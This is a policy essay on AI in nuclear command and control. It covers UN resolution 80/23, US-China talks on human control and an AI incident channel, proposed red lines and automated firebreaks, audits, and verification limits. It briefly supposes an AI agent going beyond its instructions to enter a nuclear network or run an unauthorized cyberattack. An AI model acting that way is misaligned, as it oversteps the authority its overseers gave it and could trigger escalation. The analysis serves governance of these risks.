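In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further than any of these governments. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect and to report voluntarily on how they carry them out, but it is not legally binding.

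The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

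France, Britain and the United States voted against the nuclear resolution even though it was close to their own 2022 policy. A vote against it does not show that a government wants machines to launch missiles, and its text contains other possible reasons for opposing it. The resolution covers entire systems rather than critical actions, asks governments to report on secret procedures, and treats human control as a stopgap until they abolish nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American warning about "centralized control over a critical technology", but that was an objection to a broader resolution on military AI, which the UN's disarmament committee approved by 166 votes to 5.

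| Text | Does it cover warning and advice? | Does it cover the decision? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | One administration's policy |
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Yes, if "critical" | Yes | Political statement |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Political statement |
| US defense act, fiscal year 2025 | Not directly | Yes, mainly its execution | Statement of policy in law |
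| China's white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Weapons in general | National policy |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not binding |
| India's statement, 2026 | No | Yes | National policy |

The 2026 NPT review conference was a chance to get Russia to promise human control of its nuclear weapons. Russia belongs to the treaty, but the General Assembly did not list it among the states that had affirmed human control. The conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and it produced no agreed commitment on AI.

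On December 4, 2026, the 75 members of another treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, did agree on a text. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early warning as well as command. But none of the 75 has nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports.

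### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks in May 2026.

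During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two leaders set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". None of the eight outcomes on the Chinese list mentions nuclear command. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

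Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the governments were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as hoping to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military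 Situations* (2026).

If Bessent is right, the new understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it covers conventional operations. That would matter because a conventional strike could lead a rival to expect a nuclear attack. But an AI system's decision to strike a single radar might not count as a "major" action, even if the radar also served nuclear forces. The evidence for the agreement is thin, since Bessent described it in a television interview and neither account quotes a joint text.

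On the same day, Trump and Xi held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Trump said the three countries were well placed to discuss reducing nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. Analysts expected no major agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The leaders' reported remarks on nuclear weapons did not address AI in nuclear command.

### What an incident channel could do

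The governments still have to decide which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

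Neither trigger would have covered the false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, because the chatbot had not broken into anything and nobody was hurt. Explaining the mistake to Beijing might also have required Washington to reveal that it was intercepting Chinese communications.

Hotlines have worked before. According to an analysis of the new channel in War on the Rocks (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Chinese officials, however, did not answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says Beijing may need days or longer to agree on a response. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a cyberattack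 by an AI system might leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it.

A slow answer could still prevent a second round of retaliation. It would be more useful to let duty officers send a few agreed messages without waiting for their leaders, such as that an AI operation was unauthorized and staff were trying to stop it. The other side would have reason to doubt these messages, since a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same ones.

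### What human control requires

Suppose satellites report missiles and an AI system combines the data into an estimate that the attack is 97% likely to be real. A second program drafts three nuclear options. The president has seven minutes to choose one, without seeing the original data or any other option. The United States would have kept its 2024 promise of human control because a person made the decision, even though software largely shaped that decision by producing the estimate and limiting the options.

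The president would need at least one adviser who could examine the satellite and radar data independently and who knew how the software tends to fail. The president would also need an option that was not on the software's list, including waiting. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by its director Daryl Kimball, warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out more creative solutions. Weapons should also launch only after a deliberate human act. A system that launched unless someone stopped it within five minutes would technically have a human in the loop, but it would launch if communications failed.

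Officers could not pick out launches from raw sensor data by hand in four minutes, so human control can't mean that people do everything. More human checks would also leave the president less time to decide. A workable version of the broad commitment to human control might let software do the detecting and sorting, provided that officers can see the evidence behind each conclusion and that no important conclusion depends on a single program.

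People can still make terrible decisions when they are fully in control. In the cabinet games by Schneider and colleagues, nine teams used nuclear weapons without any machine deciding for them. The promise also does not require more than one person to make the decision, so an American president who ordered a launch against all advice would satisfy it.

An armed force could measure how much control its officers have by planting errors in an AI system's output during exercises and counting how many they catch. If crews caught 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 68% to 99%. This measure is rough, but it is more informative than checking that an officer was present.

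### Why outsiders can't check

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count warheads on missiles. A commitment to keep humans in control of launch decisions is harder to verify, because it depends on software. A program that recommends a launch and one that carries it out may differ by a single setting, which staff could change after the inspectors left. Even if a government showed its code to a rival, the rival could not be sure that this was the code in use or that there was no second system elsewhere. No government would want to show its code, because a rival could search it for ways to block a launch order.

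The human part of the launch process is just as hard to inspect. An inspector could confirm that a launch requires two officers to turn keys, but not whether those officers would question an order or whether an AI system had shaped the president's beliefs before the order.

A promise to keep humans in control may be useful even if nobody can verify it. An engineer can treat it as a design requirement, and an officer can cite it when a contractor proposes to remove a human step. Leaders also want to keep the launch decision for themselves, so a promise not to delegate it to AI needs the least checking. They have much more reason to cheat on a promise to keep AI out of warning or planning, where it might give them an advantage.

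### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies write the terms on which armed forces use their models, so they might be able to enforce some limits. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not nuclear command. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would prohibit letting a model launch a missile by itself, but it would still allow an officer to use the model to summarize a missile warning, which is the more likely use.

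A company also can't easily see what a customer's staff do with its model on a classified network. If the company objects, the customer can leave, as the Pentagon has mostly done with Anthropic.

The military has a good argument against letting a supplier decide case by case how its model may be used, because an officer with minutes to assess an attack can't call a company for permission. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company make such choices. But a supplier can set limits before delivery and state in writing which uses it has not tested. If a contract stated that nobody had tested a model on missile warnings, a commander who used it for that purpose would at least have to disregard the contract openly.

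### Red lines and automatic barriers

Shortly before the September summit, two participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published proposals for their governments. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons and on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also called for both countries to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

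The rule on cyberattacks adds more to existing promises than the others do. An AI agent that went beyond its instructions and entered a nuclear network could look exactly like the start of an attack. Governments would also give up little by accepting the rule, since they have few good reasons to let software decide by itself to attack another country's nuclear command.

The rule would still allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command. In the cabinet games, people chose to combine cyberattacks with strikes on nuclear forces. A pledge by both countries not to attack each other's nuclear command at all would be safer, but harder to keep in a war, because some of the satellites and radars it would protect also direct conventional weapons. The rule also works only if the people writing the software know which networks are nuclear, and governments keep much of that secret.

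Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could check every target proposed by software for conventional targeting against a list of sites connected with nuclear forces, and hold back any match until a senior officer reviewed it. If the software proposed 5,000 targets a day and the firebreak held back 1% of them, reviewing each for ten minutes would take a little over eight hours of officers' time a day. At 20%, it would take about 167 hours, and officers would probably start approving targets without much thought.

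The barrier would miss any site that wasn't on the list. In nuclear command, a barrier raises the old conflict between ensuring that weapons always launch when ordered and ensuring that they never launch by mistake, because a program that blocks a mistaken launch could also block a retaliatory one. Barriers are therefore easier to justify in conventional targeting, where wrongly blocking a strike usually only delays it.

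### Reports, audits and assessment before use

In Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly asks governments to voluntarily tell other states how they keep humans in control. A government's report would be more useful if it stated whether AI may combine satellite and radar data before officers see them, and whether staff must label AI-assisted intelligence, since repeating that "a human makes the decision" would add nothing. Disclosing these rules would give an enemy little help. Governments could still lie, but a specific lie is riskier than a vague statement because a leak or a defector could expose it.

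Independent auditors with security clearances could check much more inside their own country. They could run the exercises with planted errors, trace a sample of assessments back to their sources, and tell lawmakers what they found. Congress's auditors did something similar after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Such an audit could find mistakes that would endanger both countries, though it would not reassure a rival.

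Assessment would come even earlier, before integration. Lin's six conditions could serve as a first test, followed by the detailed studies that Shanahan has called for. Armed forces would have to repeat these studies whenever a supplier updated its model, and assess each new connection between conventional and nuclear systems.

### Giving up prompt launch

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This would do more than any rule about software to give people time to use their control. A president who had decided in advance to ride out an attack could wait for the radar data, and then wait to see whether anything exploded. It would be clear within half an hour if a warning was false, whether it came from a person or a machine.

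Waiting is also risky, because the United States could lose the missiles in its silos and the president might die before giving an order. The country would therefore have to rely on submarines and on communications that survive an attack. Supporters of the present posture worry that an enemy might find a first strike more attractive if it expected to destroy the silos before the missiles were launched.

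A country could announce that it would wait before launching, but a rival could not verify this, and the president could change the policy in a moment. Physical steps, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, would be easier to see and slower to reverse. But in a crisis, each side might rush to put its warheads back before the other did. Removing the silo missiles would avoid that rush, but it would also shrink the force and leave an enemy fewer targets to destroy.

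### Fear of constraint

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump has opposed global rules he thinks could constrain AI and has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Beijing suspects that Washington wants to preserve its lead, and argues that safety should not become a pretext for blocking technology. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

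These fears are reasonable when applied to a general limit on military AI. The same model can write a maintenance schedule or identify a missile launcher, so a rival could easily hide forbidden work, and the country that obeyed the rule would fall behind. A limit on AI in early warning could also prohibit software that catches false alarms. The War on the Rocks analysis concludes that formal arms control for AI is unlikely for such reasons, and that voluntary measures such as the incident channel are preferable because they would not slow either country's research.

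The fears apply much less to a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command on their own. Bessent said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and he is probably right about these two acts. If China secretly broke the ban, the United States would be in more danger, but automating its own launches would not make it safer.
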